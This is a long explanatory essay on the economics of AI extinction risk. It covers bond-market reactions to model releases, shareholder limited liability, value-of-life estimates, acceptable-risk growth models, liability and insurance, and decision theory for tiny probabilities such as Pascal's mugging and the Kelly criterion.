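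*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) makes the pattern even harder to interpret. Almost all the models in Andrews and Farboodi's study were closed, meaning that the developer does not release the model's parameters. Björkegren added more open models, which anyone can download and modify, bringing the sample to 24 closed and 23 open models. Yields on 30-year bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around closed releases but rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around open ones. The average change across all 47 was close to zero.

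The difference between open and closed releases held up in most of Björkegren's checks, although the rise around open releases was harder to distinguish from chance. Neither the models' quality nor their distance from the best available model explained the difference, and results for open models did not clearly depend on whether the developer was Chinese. Open and closed models use similar technology, so it is hard to see why open releases would change the perceived risk of extinction in the opposite direction from closed ones. Investors may expect the two kinds of model to benefit different companies or to require different investments. Andrews and Farboodi later added releases from Meta and DeepSeek, whose main models were open, and still found falls around releases that led forecasters to expect general AI sooner, though with less statistical significance.

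Investors seem to respond to AI news when they price bonds with no direct connection to AI. But no one has yet shown how much of that response, if any, is due to extinction risk.

### Should people who fear extinction short the market?

The economist Tyler Cowen has argued that people who worry about existential risk should short the market. To short a share, an investor borrows it, sells it and buys it back later to return it, profiting if the price has fallen. If people who worry about extinction never make this bet, the argument goes, perhaps they don't believe their own forecasts.

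A short seller can't enjoy a profit after extinction. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 10% chance that humanity dies out next year, and expects shares to return 4% more than cash if it survives. Shorting $100 of shares loses $4 in that case. If extinction comes without warning, no one can use any profit from the bet. The investor gains only if the market falls early enough for them to close the position and spend the money.

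Suppose shares would fall by 60% after such a warning. With a 10% chance of extinction, the bet then breaks even if 60% of extinctions come with a warning, because the expected gain (0.10 × 0.60 × $60) and the expected loss (0.90 × $4) are both $3.60. If a dollar in humanity's last months is worth half as much as usual, the bet loses on average even when a warning is certain. With a 1% chance of extinction, the expected gain is at most 60 cents and the expected loss is nearly $4.

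Share prices might not fall before human extinction. Chow and colleagues point out that the prospect of AI has an unclear effect on shares, because faster growth could raise company profits while the risk of extinction makes those profits worth less. If the risk comes from companies racing to build very profitable AI, their shares could keep rising until extinction.

Betting on higher interest rates follows more directly from the theory. If other investors came to share the fear and the yield on a bond with a single payment in 30 years rose from 4% to 6%, the bond's price would fall by 44%. Someone who had shorted it could take the profit long before any catastrophe. But the bet depends on other investors changing their minds in time. In a March 2026 podcast interview, Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin was still discussing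 why even Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not shown up in interest rates.

A simpler option for someone who expects extinction to come without warning is to save less and spend more now, or to borrow. A ten-year loan at 5% requires a repayment of $163 for every $100 borrowed. If there is a 20% chance of extinction before the loan is due, the expected repayment is $130, as if the interest rate were about 2.7%. The borrower must still repay the full $163 if humanity survives, so borrowing makes sense only for someone with good uses for the money today.

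People who want to fund work to reduce the risk of extinction from AI may have a reason to own AI shares. Those shares would probably do best if AI advanced quickly, which is also when money for safety work might be most useful. Short positions would lose money in that case. Shorting makes more sense for someone who expects AI to cause a war or a financial crash that most people survive, because they could still use the profits.

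## What does the price leave out of the loss to everyone else?

An investor deciding whether to hold or short AI shares weighs personal gains and losses. An AI developer's choices also affect people who own none of its shares, and the share price excludes most of what those people could lose because shareholders have limited liability.

### How limited liability rewards risk

In 1974 the economist Robert Merton described a company's shares as an option to buy the company's assets from its lenders by repaying the debt. If the assets are worth V and the debt is D, the shares pay max(V − D, 0), which has the same form as the real option's payoff.

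Suppose a company owes $80 million. A safe plan leaves it with assets worth $100 million, so lenders get $80 million and shareholders get $20 million. A gamble leaves it with either $150 million or $30 million, with equal chances. Shareholders then get $70 million or nothing, an average of $35 million, and lenders get an average of $55 million. On average, the gamble leaves the company's assets worth $10 million less than the safe plan does, but shareholders gain $15 million because lenders lose $25 million.

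Lenders can anticipate this, so they charge more interest or limit risk-taking in the loan terms. Most people whom a product might harm can't do the same, because they have no contract with its maker. Even if an AI developer has no debt, its shareholders still hold an option of this kind, with the public in the lenders' position.

Suppose a developer can choose between a safe plan and a risky one. The safe plan makes the company worth $1.0 trillion. The risky plan has a 90% chance of making it worth $1.5 trillion and a 10% chance of causing human extinction. If shareholders consider only the value of their shares, they prefer the risky plan, because its expected value to them is 0.9 × $1.5 trillion, or $1.35 trillion.

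Shareholders would die too. A shareholder who values their own life at $10 million loses $1 million on average from a 10% chance of death and gains 35% on their shares, so they are better off with the safe plan if they have less than about $2.9 million in the company. People who own many companies have a further reason to object, because a chance of extinction lowers the prices of all assets. If the world's other shares are worth $100 trillion, a 10% chance of extinction lowers their value by $10 trillion, nearly 30 times what the developer's shareholders gain.

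The developer's share price would still rise. A trader can't stop the plan by refusing to buy, so they face the same risk of death either way, and that risk doesn't change what the share is worth to them. The price can therefore jump on news of a plan that most shareholders would vote against.

### A price on the lives at risk

Governments often have to decide how much to spend on preventing deaths. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life. US agencies use figures of about $10 million or more, according to Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*

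In a world of 8.2 billion people, a 5% chance of extinction means 410 million expected deaths. If each life is valued at $10 million, the expected loss is about $4,100 trillion, or 41 years of world output at $100 trillion a year. The developer's risky plan has a 10% chance of extinction, so its expected loss is $8,200 trillion, and it brings shareholders $0.35 trillion. Customers and workers might also gain, but even 50 times the shareholders' gain would be only $17.5 trillion.

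The $10 million figure is American, and most people can afford to pay far less for safety. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) values a life at roughly 100 times a person's yearly consumption, an estimate he hopes is accurate to within a factor of ten or so. If the world consumes $75 trillion a year, that is about $0.9 million per life, and a 5% chance of extinction costs $375 trillion. The lower figure reflects what people can pay and doesn't mean that poorer people's lives matter less. The two estimates of the loss differ by a factor of 11, but both are more than a thousand times the shareholders' gain.

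There is a problem with both of them, however. Someone who would pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk will not necessarily pay $500,000 to remove a 5% risk, because most people don't have $500,000. The utility function that Weitzman uses allows for this. If γ, which measures how fast marginal utility falls, is 2 and a life is worth 100 times yearly consumption, then the share of a year's consumption that someone would pay to remove a risk q is

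100q ÷ (1 + 100q)

| Risk of death removed | Payment by simple multiplication | Payment by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.1% of a year's consumption | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 9% |
| 1% | 100% | 50% |
| 5% | 500% | 83% |
| 10% | 1,000% | 91% |

For the small risks that safety agencies deal with, the two methods give the same answer. At a 5% risk, simple multiplication gives $375 trillion, six times the roughly $62 trillion that the world would pay. People could pay more than the formula allows if they spread the cost over many years.

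The size of the omitted loss also depends on whether people have a right to safety or must pay for it. If they have that right, the developer has to buy their consent. In the same model, a person would want 11% more consumption that year to accept a 0.1% risk of death, and about twice their usual consumption to accept 0.5%. Above about 1%, no amount of money would be enough.

Both methods also treat extinction as a large number of separate deaths. They therefore count a disaster that is certain to kill a tenth of humanity as equally bad as a 10% chance that everyone dies. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, uses this assumption but notes that many people find the chance of extinction worse. If a tenth of humanity died, the survivors could still have children and rebuild.

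### The dismal theorem

Weitzman used climate change to argue that the loss from a catastrophe might be too large to calculate. By his own "unbelievably crude" estimate, doubling greenhouse gases had about a 1% chance of eventually warming the world by more than 20°C.

The model has two dates, the present and about two centuries from now. People dislike risk at every level of consumption, and their prior knowledge doesn't rule out a very wide range of outcomes. Because they have to estimate that range from limited data, expected marginal utility is infinite, as in Weitzman's work on asset prices.

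To get a finite number, Weitzman adds a minimum level of consumption, below which people die. He ties it to the value of a statistical life, or rather to something like the value of civilization. If that value is 100 times yearly consumption per person, the minimum is about 1% of today's consumption, falling to about 0.1% if the value is 1,000 times.

People would give up some consumption today for one more guaranteed unit in the future. According to the dismal theorem, the amount they would give up rises without limit as the value of civilization does, however many observations they have.

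The theorem concerns the price of one extra unit, so it doesn't prove that society should pay an unlimited amount to avoid catastrophe. Nobody can give up more than they have. If the value of a life in the payment formula above rises from 100 times consumption toward infinity, the payment rises toward 100% of consumption but never exceeds it. That limit is still alarmingly high, since it applies to any risk above zero.

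The theorem is also hard to apply to extinction. Once consumption falls below the survival level, Weitzman holds the value of a dollar at its maximum instead of setting it to zero. That maximum is about 10,000 times today's value if the survival level is 1% of today's consumption. Setting the value to zero would lower the price, but the price would still rise without limit as the survival level approached zero, because of the worlds in which people barely survive.

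Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objects to the theorem's utility function, which falls to minus infinity as consumption approaches zero. It implies that society should pay, say, $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of impact is one in 10 to the power of a million. Nordhaus argues that societies actually tolerate tiny chances of ruin when prevention is extremely expensive. He adds that the theorem leaves out policy. If nothing can stop the worst asteroids, they shouldn't affect how much people spend on stopping the others.

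Nordhaus also tested whether the tails of real economic disasters are fat enough to make expected marginal utility infinite. He collected falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. The tail index was 4.22 for falls of more than about 15%, and 2.36 for the few above 70%. Two other samples gave 2.31 and 3.87. He concluded that expected marginal utility would be infinite only if people were more averse to risk than they normally appear to be.

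This evidence is less reassuring than Nordhaus suggests. He puts the limit on γ at one more than the tail index, but because he measured the index from cumulative probabilities, the limit should be the index itself. Under this lower limit, expected marginal utility is finite in all four samples when γ is 2, but infinite in three of them when γ is 4, the value in Chen's model of AI shares. National disasters may also be a poor guide to a global one, since a ruined country can usually trade with others or get help from them.

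In a 2011 symposium with Weitzman and Nordhaus, Robert Pindyck argued that unlimited marginal utility makes little sense. Once marginal utility has a limit, a thin-tailed risk can justify more spending than a fat-tailed one. Antony Millner reviewed the debate in 2013 and thought that a broader version of the theorem could answer the objections about policy and the shape of the tail. He found the objection to the utility function much stronger, but pointed out that accepting it leaves society to decide how bad a catastrophe is.

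Weitzman had anticipated some of the criticism. In 2009 he accepted that a limit on utility or damages would make the loss finite, but warned that it could still be huge and would depend on a limit nobody understands. In the symposium, Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was "far more committed to the simple basic ideas" than to the technicalities. The critics are right that the loss need not be infinite, but it is still hard to estimate, as Weitzman warned.

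### How much risk is faster growth worth?

An AI developer might reply that if we refused all risk, people would miss out on the growth that AI could bring. Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* weighs that growth against the risk of extinction. In one version of the model, AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year but brings a one-time chance that everyone dies. Jones uses the $10 million value of a life to calculate that a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption. The table shows the highest chance of extinction worth accepting.

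| γ | AI raises growth to 10% | AI also halves the death rate | AI makes consumption infinite, death rate unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

When γ is close to 1, people keep benefiting a lot from extra wealth and will take great risks for it, but when γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth adds little to a life that is already comfortable. But people accept more risk if AI halves the death rate, because they then gain more years of life, which is what extinction would take from them.

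The result can also be very sensitive to the chance of extinction. In a simpler version, society chooses how long to run AI that adds 10% to consumption each year. With γ at 1 and a 1% yearly chance of extinction, society should run the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer and brings a total extinction risk of about one in three. If the yearly chance is 2%, society should not run the AI at all.

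In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) find that far less risk is acceptable. They compare growth of 30% a year with AI to 1.75% without it, and discount future welfare at 3% a year. The highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction is 45% when γ is 1, but only 0.28% when γ is 1.5 and about 0.001% when γ is 2.

Most of the gap between the risk Growiec and Prettner find acceptable and the risk Jones does comes from how they value life. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to survive, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. Anyone that far above subsistence has little to gain from growth and a lot to lose by dying. When γ is 1.5, a year of life in their model is worth about 430 times a year's consumption. Replacing 430 with Jones's figure of six in the same equations raises the acceptable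 risk from 0.28% to about 16%.

They also estimate what people would pay for safety if AI is coming anyway. With γ at 1, people would give up 87.5% of their consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. This finding is more robust, since the figure is still about 80% with Jones's value of life. Growiec and Prettner also consider a danger that rises with the logarithm of consumption. With γ at 1.5 or 2, society should refuse the technology unless consumption has almost no effect on the danger.

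These models show that two people who agree on the probability of extinction can reasonably disagree about whether to build the technology, because they value extra wealth differently. None of the models estimates that probability. A share price does not settle the disagreement, since it leaves out the lives of people who would never have owned the shares.

### How much to spend on reducing the risk

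In a 2025 paper, Jones assumes that AI will be developed and asks how much society should spend to make it safer. In the main example, AI poses a 1% risk of extinction, which arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's output would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of output each year for the decade, which cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

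Since nobody knows these inputs, Jones ran 10 million simulations. He varied the chance of extinction from 0 to 2%, the share of that risk that spending could remove from none to all, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. In 65% of the simulations, society should spend at least 1% of output a year on reducing the risk. In a third, it should spend nothing, mostly because the risk is small or money does little to reduce it. The average over all the simulations is 8.1% of output, and it rises to 20.7% if the chance of extinction can be as high as 10% instead of 2%.

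Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of output in response to a mortality risk of around 0.3%. The comparison makes large sums seem less strange, but people knew that staying at home would reduce infections. It is much less certain how much spending would reduce AI risk, and Jones chose a range for that effect without data on what safety research achieves.

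These figures count only people alive today. If future generations together count as much as two average present-day lives for each living person, the main estimate rises from 15.8% to 29.5%. The philosopher David Thorstad argued in 2023 that the value of all possible future generations need not outweigh everything else if the danger stays high.

Suppose humanity faces a 20% chance of extinction every century. It would then complete four more centuries on average. Eliminating the risk this century, but not in later ones, raises that average to five. If the risk is 1% per century, the same change raises the average from 99 to 100. In general, if each completed century is worth v and the chance of extinction is always r, the future is worth v(1 − r)/r, and making this century perfectly safe adds exactly v. A higher risk makes protection this century more likely to matter, but it also shortens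 the future being protected, and the two effects cancel.

Removing this century's extinction risk is worth much more if humanity is passing through a short dangerous period. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one, removing this century's risk adds 200 centuries to humanity's expected future. Jones also assumes a single dangerous period, but justifies large spending without relying on the distant future. Permanent reductions in risk are also worth more than temporary ones. Cutting the risk from 20% to 10% in every century raises the expected number of centuries humanity survives from four to nine.

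### Can courts or insurers bring the loss into the price?

The usual remedy for harm to outsiders is to make the company pay for it. If shareholders expect to pay for all the damage their company causes, the expected payments lower the share price and managers have a reason to be careful.

This works only up to the value of the company. Suppose a developer worth $1.5 trillion has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but shareholders can expect to lose at most $15 billion. They would therefore reject a $50 billion safety measure that removed the danger, even though it would prevent twice that much in expected damage to the public. The legal scholar Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986.

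Compulsory insurance can help. An insurer that had to cover the full $10 trillion would charge at least $100 billion and would lower the premium for a developer that bought the safety measure. But the insurer has to be able to pay, and Anthropic warned in its prospectus of damage beyond what the whole insurance industry could cover. Nuclear power raised the same problem in the United States. A 1957 law limits what the nuclear industry must pay after an accident, and the industry's insurance and shared funds now total about $16 billion.

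Extinction would eliminate the remedy, because there would be no one to bring a lawsuit, no court to hear it and no shareholders to pay damages. An insurer could promise any sum in the event of extinction without ever having to pay it, so it would have no reason to inspect the developer's safety work, and competition would drive the premium to nearly zero.

In 2024 the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a way to make AI developers pay for risking a catastrophe that would leave no one alive to collect damages. When an AI system caused a smaller accident that could have been far worse, courts would add punitive damages for the risk of the larger catastrophe.

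Weil's proposal would give developers more reason to prevent the kinds of accident that come before a catastrophe, but it could not make them account for the full loss. At $10 million per life, extinction costs $82,000 trillion, and a court can take at most $1.5 trillion from this developer. For the expected damages to match the expected loss, smaller accidents would have to be about 55,000 times as likely as extinction, or 5,000 times as likely at the lower worldwide value of life. If a system caused extinction without any earlier accident, its developer would never pay damages.

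A government could instead charge the developer before it takes the risk. For a one in a million chance of extinction, the charge would be $82 billion at the American value of life or $7.5 billion at the worldwide one, which a large company could pay. For a 1% chance, it would be at least $75 trillion, which amounts to a ban. But regulators would have to tell a one in a million risk from a one in a hundred thousand risk, and they can't get that estimate from share prices or past accidents. Jones raises the possibility of taxing GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI, and spending the revenue on safety research. This tax doesn't require an estimate of the risk, but a careful developer would pay as much per chip as a reckless one.

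## Should tiny chances of enormous payoffs count in full?

A charge of $82 billion for a one in a million chance of extinction comes from multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss. Investors make the same kind of calculation when they pay for a remote chance that a company will own much of the economy. Many people feel that the calculation goes wrong once the probability is small enough. Philosophers and economists have tried for three centuries to say where it goes wrong, and each proposal has consequences that are hard to accept.

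### From expected money to expected utility

In 1738 the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli proposed judging a gamble by its expected utility instead of its average payout. Utility measures how much an outcome is worth to someone, and expected utility is the average of the possible outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Bernoulli suggested that the utility of wealth is its logarithm, so every doubling of wealth adds the same amount of utility.

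This gives a finite value to the St. Petersburg game, in which the prize starts at $2 and doubles with each toss. The expected utility is

½ log 2 + ¼ log 4 + ⅛ log 8 + … = 2 log 2 = log 4

so a player who owns nothing else should find the game exactly as good as $4, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calculates. Richer players can afford to pay more for a ticket. By the same method, someone with $1,000 should pay up to about $11, and someone with $1 million up to about $21.

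In 1934 Karl Menger, another mathematician, pointed out that the prizes can grow faster. Suppose they are $100, $10,000, $100 million, $10 quadrillion and so on, with the number of zeros doubling at each toss. The logarithms of these prizes (in base 10) are 2, 4, 8 and 16, so each outcome adds 1 to the expected utility, and the total is infinite again. Menger's method can produce an infinite total for any utility function without an upper limit, because a large enough prize can always make up for the falling probability.

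A player may be willing to pay only a finite price for a game with infinite expected utility. In 1977 the economist Paul Samuelson distinguished the most a player would pay for a game from the least they would accept for not playing it. *Time Resolution of the St. Petersburg Paradox* (Varma, 2013) uses this distinction to defend Menger. A player with logarithmic utility would refuse any fixed sum offered in place of the faster game, but the most they can pay to play it depends on their wealth.

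### A mugging and a series of trades

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named the modern version of the problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007. In Bostrom (2009), *Pascal's mugging*, a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal to hand over his wallet in return for a larger sum the next day. Pascal puts the chance of getting back ten times his money at perhaps 1 in 1,000. When the mugger offers 2,000 times, Pascal trusts him much less. If Pascal's trust falls faster than the promises grow, no promise is large enough to justify handing over the wallet.

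The mugger then says that he has magical powers and can grant any finite number of happy days. Pascal makes the mistake of fixing the probability before hearing the prize. He puts the chance that the mugger has these powers and will deliver at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion. At those odds the offer is worth 100 days on average, and Pascal, who values each extra day equally, gives up the wallet.

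Allowing for error in Pascal's estimate of the mugger's honesty changes how big the promised prize must be, but some prize is still big enough. Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, supposes that half of such muggers have a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest and half a 10⁻²⁰ chance, and that Pascal can't tell them apart. If he guesses the higher figure, an offer that seems worth 1.5 wallets is really worth about 0.75, and he should refuse. If he guesses the lower figure, the mugger has to promise far more to make the offer look equally good, and it is really worth about 7,500 wallets. The case where he guesses too high is useful to investors, who tend to notice the long shots whose chances they have overestimated.

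Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, reach the same conclusion without assuming that anyone maximizes expected utility. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 99.9%. Each later ticket offers ten times as many years as the one before, with 99.9% of its chance of success. After 50,000 trades, the person holds a ticket for 10^50,000 years with a less than 1 in 10²¹ chance of success, and dies that night. Each trade looks excellent, yet the last ticket seems far worse than the first.

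The only options are to accept the last ticket, to reject one of the trades, or to give up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. The first option requires a *reckless* theory, under which, for any sure good and any probability above zero, some finite prize is large enough to make the gamble better. The second requires a *timid* theory, under which at some point no increase in the prize, however large, can make up for a tiny drop in its probability. Beckstead and Thomas do not settle on an answer, though they are not inclined to give up transitivity.

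Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* accepts the reckless option, a position most philosophers call fanaticism. His main example is a donor who can either save a life for certain by paying for malaria nets or fund research with a tiny chance of creating infinitely many happy lives. Wilkinson admits that choosing the research seems absurd, but doubts that we should trust this reaction, citing an experiment in which some people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. He concedes that the series of trades alone may not persuade anyone, since a critic can refuse one of them. His stronger arguments concern what else the critic must then accept.

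One argument against discounting tiny chances of enormous payoffs starts from the idea that multiplying all the payoffs by the same number shouldn't change which gamble is better. A "timid" theory, which does discount such chances, must either break this rule or become extremely sensitive to tiny changes in probability. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, also concludes that the intuitions against fanaticism, which lets a tiny chance of a large enough payoff outweigh a certain modest one, can't be upheld in full generality.

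### What recklessness costs

Someone who is reckless about years of life will give up any finite lifespan for a one in a trillion chance of a long enough one. Living forever would be better still, so they must also prefer a one in a trillion chance of that, or any other chance above zero, to any finite lifespan. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* points out that nobody can be completely sure infinite value is impossible, so a fanatic would in practice have to spend their life pursuing it.

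Problems arise even when every prize is finite. In *Infinite Prospects*, Russell and Isaacs (2020) imagine Lin, who values every dollar equally and owns a ticket for the St. Petersburg game. A stranger offers her $100 to swap it for a ticket to a separate but identical game, and Lin pays $50 for a ride to make the swap. When she arrives, she learns that the stranger's ticket has won only $16. Her own ticket is worth more to her than any finite sum, so she refuses the swap, as she would have done whatever the other ticket had won, and goes home $50 poorer.

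Russell and Isaacs conclude that the game has no fair price for Lin. It is worth more to her than any finite sum. But the game always pays a finite amount, so it is worth less to her than any guaranteed prize that she values above every finite sum. Inventing an infinite number to represent the game's value therefore doesn't help.

The Pasadena game has no defined expected value, because the sum of its probability-weighted gains and losses depends on the order in which you add them. Ordinary expected utility theory therefore can't explain why the Altadena game, which always pays one dollar more, is better.

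The philosopher Kenny Easwaran suggested in 2008 that the Pasadena game is worth about 0.69. If the number of plays is fixed in advance and large enough, the average result will very probably be close to that figure, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. This is a reason to prefer one order of addition over the others, but it depends on repetition, and a society that weighs enormous gains from AI against enormous losses will take that gamble only once.

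### A ceiling on utility

The most direct way to block Menger's games and the mugger is to give utility an upper limit. A simple function that does this is

u = W ÷ (W + k)

where W is wealth and k is the level of wealth at which utility reaches half its maximum of 1. The table uses a k of $1 million and shows the sure sum that is as good as each game for someone who owns nothing else.

| Measure of value | Original game | Menger's faster game |
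|---|---|---|
| Average payout | infinite | infinite |
| Logarithm | $4 | infinite |
| W ÷ (W + $1 million) | $19 | $336,000 |

Both games now have a finite value, but the value of the faster game depends heavily on k. If k is $100 million, the faster game is worth about $23 million, while the original is worth only $26.

The ceiling also makes very large outcomes nearly equal in utility. With a k of $1 million, $1 billion has a utility of 0.9990 and $1 trillion has a utility of 0.999999. A billionaire with this function would turn down a gamble with a 99.9% chance of making them a thousand times richer and a 0.1% chance of losing them everything. Many people would find that choice sensible for a billionaire who spends the money on themselves.

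Bounding utility is much less sensible when the payoff is lives saved. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a raffle with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people. Someone offers to change the rules so that a win saves 10,000, except that one win in a hundred saves only 999. The new raffle is clearly better. Now repeat the change a thousand times, each time multiplying the larger prize by ten and reducing the smaller one by one life. The result is a 9.9% chance of saving an astronomical number of people and a 0.1% chance of winning but saving nobody. A person with bounded utility must say that at least one of these improvements made things worse.

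Bounded utility also makes the value of helping people here depend on how well things are going elsewhere. If distant galaxies already contain enough happy lives to bring total utility near its upper bound, ending poverty on Earth adds almost nothing to it.

A floor under utility causes even greater difficulties. Suppose the badness of a disaster that kills D people is D ÷ (D + 1 billion). With 8 billion people alive, losing half of them scores 0.80 and losing all of them scores 0.89. A planner using this scale would prefer an 89% chance of human extinction to the certain death of half of humanity. Different numbers would give a less extreme result, but any floor eventually makes a planner take reckless risks of making an already terrible disaster worse.

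So a ceiling on utility is easy to defend for an investor's own spending but hard to defend for a government or a charity. The standard utility function in finance already has such a ceiling when γ is above 1, as economists commonly assume.

### Ignoring small probabilities

In 1714 Nicolaus Bernoulli, Daniel's cousin, suggested treating very small probabilities as zero. The naturalist Buffon later proposed a threshold of 1 in 10,000. He reasoned that a healthy man of 56 ignores the chance of dying within a day, which mortality tables put at about 1 in 10,000. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton (2019) revives the idea as an answer to Pascal's mugger. He argues that people who follow expected utility will very probably end up poor for no benefit.

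In *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?*, Smith (2014) gives a different reason: rationality can't require infinite precision, so a decision-maker need not consider outcomes of arbitrarily low probability. Smith lets the probability threshold vary from one gamble to another. This approach gives the Pasadena game a definite value. If a player drops every outcome less likely than 1 in 1,000 and makes no other adjustment, the remaining probability-weighted payoffs add up to about 0.75.

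Wilkinson replies that if a rule needs some tolerance, the rule with that tolerance added needs it too. Someone who may ignore probabilities below 1 in 10,000 may then ignore those slightly above it, and so on up to certainty. But an exact threshold has strange effects for probabilities just above and below it. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, observes that people who exclude an outcome stop caring whether the risk of it is small or much smaller, and how bad the outcome would be.

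A more basic problem with ignoring outcomes below a probability threshold is that the result depends on how the outcomes are divided. A shuffled deck of cards can end up in about 8 × 10⁶⁷ orders, and one of them is certain to occur, but the probability of each is far below any practical threshold. Similarly, a company might have a 1% chance of being worth over $10 trillion, but much less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being worth any particular amount above that, to the nearest dollar. An investor with a threshold of 1 in 10,000 would count the company's success if a spreadsheet listed it as one outcome, but ignore it if the spreadsheet listed each dollar value separately.

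Pooling investments raises the same problem. Suppose a fund owns 1,000 independent startups, each with a 1 in 20,000 chance of a spectacular success. Buffon would ignore that chance for each startup. But the fund has almost a 5% chance of at least one success, which he would count. The fund would then be worth more than its holdings combined, although it does nothing except hold them.

*A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) makes the same point, noting that some gambles consist entirely of unlikely outcomes, none of which we should ignore. To fix this, Beckstead and Thomas suggest ranking the outcomes from worst to best and ignoring only the extreme ends, except to break ties. The result then no longer depends on how the outcomes are divided, but it still depends on where the threshold is set. Creating 10⁸⁰ happy lives with a probability just below the threshold would be no better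 than creating one life with a probability just above it.

For a fat-tailed investment, the valuation can depend on the threshold below which probabilities are ignored. With a tail index of 1.1, the mean is 11 times the smallest possible outcome. It falls to about 5.1 times if the top 1 in 1,000 outcomes are ignored, 6.2 times if the top 1 in 10,000 are ignored, and 7.9 times if the top 1 in a million are ignored. The arguments for a threshold don't establish which of these an analyst should use.

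### Giving small probabilities less weight

The philosopher Lara Buchak's 2013 theory includes every outcome but lets cautious people give more weight to the bad ones. In one version, a chance p of doing at least as well as some outcome counts as p². A 10% chance of a prize then counts as 1%, and a one-in-a-million chance counts as one in a trillion.

To value a gamble, one starts with the worst outcome and adds each further improvement multiplied by the weighted chance of getting it. In the St. Petersburg game, the player is sure of $2, has a ½ chance of at least $2 more, a ¼ chance of at least another $4, and so on. If every dollar has the same utility, the value is

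2 + (½)² × 2 + (¼)² × 4 + (⅛)² × 8 + … = $3

But if the prizes quadruple with each toss instead of doubling, the value is infinite again. Beckstead and Thomas show that the problem is general. A prize with utility u and probability p is worth r(p) × u, where r(p) is the weight. As long as the weight is above zero, a large enough u will outweigh any sure good. With risk-weighting, Pascal would require a bigger promise, but he would still need a ceiling on utility or a threshold in order to refuse every promise.

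### Betting for growth

Gamblers and investors have another answer, which seems to avoid utility altogether. In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out what fraction of one's money to stake in a series of bets so that it grows as fast as possible in the long run. If a bet wins with probability p and each dollar staked earns a profit of b dollars, the fraction is

f = p − (1 − p) ÷ b

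For a bet at even odds with a 60% chance of winning, f, the fraction of wealth staked, is 20%, and wealth typically grows by about 2% per bet. Staking everything each time raises the average gain to 20% per bet, but after 20 bets only about one gambler in 27,000 has any money left.

Under the Kelly criterion, the fraction of wealth an investor stakes never exceeds the probability of winning, however large the payoff. An investor with a one in a million chance of an enormous return will therefore stake at most a millionth of their wealth, which is close to what many people think Pascal should have done.

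The physicist Ole Peters argued in 2011 that growth rates resolve the St. Petersburg paradox without appealing to utility. In his view, a player should accept the game only at a price that lets their wealth grow over time. Varma replies that Bernoulli's logarithmic utility function gives the same price. He adds that time isn't essential to the game, because a single random number between 0 and 1 could determine the prize without a series of tosses.

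Samuelson had made the deeper criticism decades earlier, in papers from 1971 and 1979. Over a long enough series, a Kelly bettor will almost certainly end up richer than someone who always stakes a different fraction. But that doesn't make Kelly's fraction best for everyone, because people may also care how far ahead or behind they end up. In the 60% bet, someone with γ = 2 does best by staking about 10% each time, whether there are 20 bets or 20,000. Someone who values every dollar equally should stake everything, even though they will almost certainly be ruined.

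Samuelson is right that Kelly's rule follows from logarithmic utility and not from the passage of time. Logarithmic utility has no upper bound, so Menger's objection still applies to the rule. An investor who follows it avoids large stakes on long shots because they can choose a small stake. If their only choice is to stake half their wealth or nothing on a one in a million chance, someone with logarithmic utility will accept once the prize reaches about 10^301,000 times their wealth. No investment could pay that, so someone with logarithmic utility is cautious enough about money in practice.

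The rule's usual defense also assumes there will be more bets. An investor can avoid bankruptcy by staking only a small fraction of their wealth each time, but extinction would end the series of bets even if they had staked nothing.

### Which chances are tiny?

In a 2023 interview, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization at 10 to 25%. That estimate covers more than extinction, but even if it referred only to extinction, acting on it would not be Pascalian reasoning, because the probability is not tiny. The range includes 17%, the chance of dying in one round of Russian roulette.

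None of the proposed limits would justify ignoring such a risk. It is at least 1,000 times Buffon's threshold, and Buchak's theory gives cautious people more reason to avoid it. Bounded utility also gives it substantial weight. Someone with $1 million and the utility function above, again with a k of $1 million, would pay at most 2p million dollars for a chance p of any prize, however large. They would pay up to $200,000 for a 10% chance and up to $2 for a one in a million chance. People can reasonably dispute Amodei's estimate, but they would need evidence about AI to do so.

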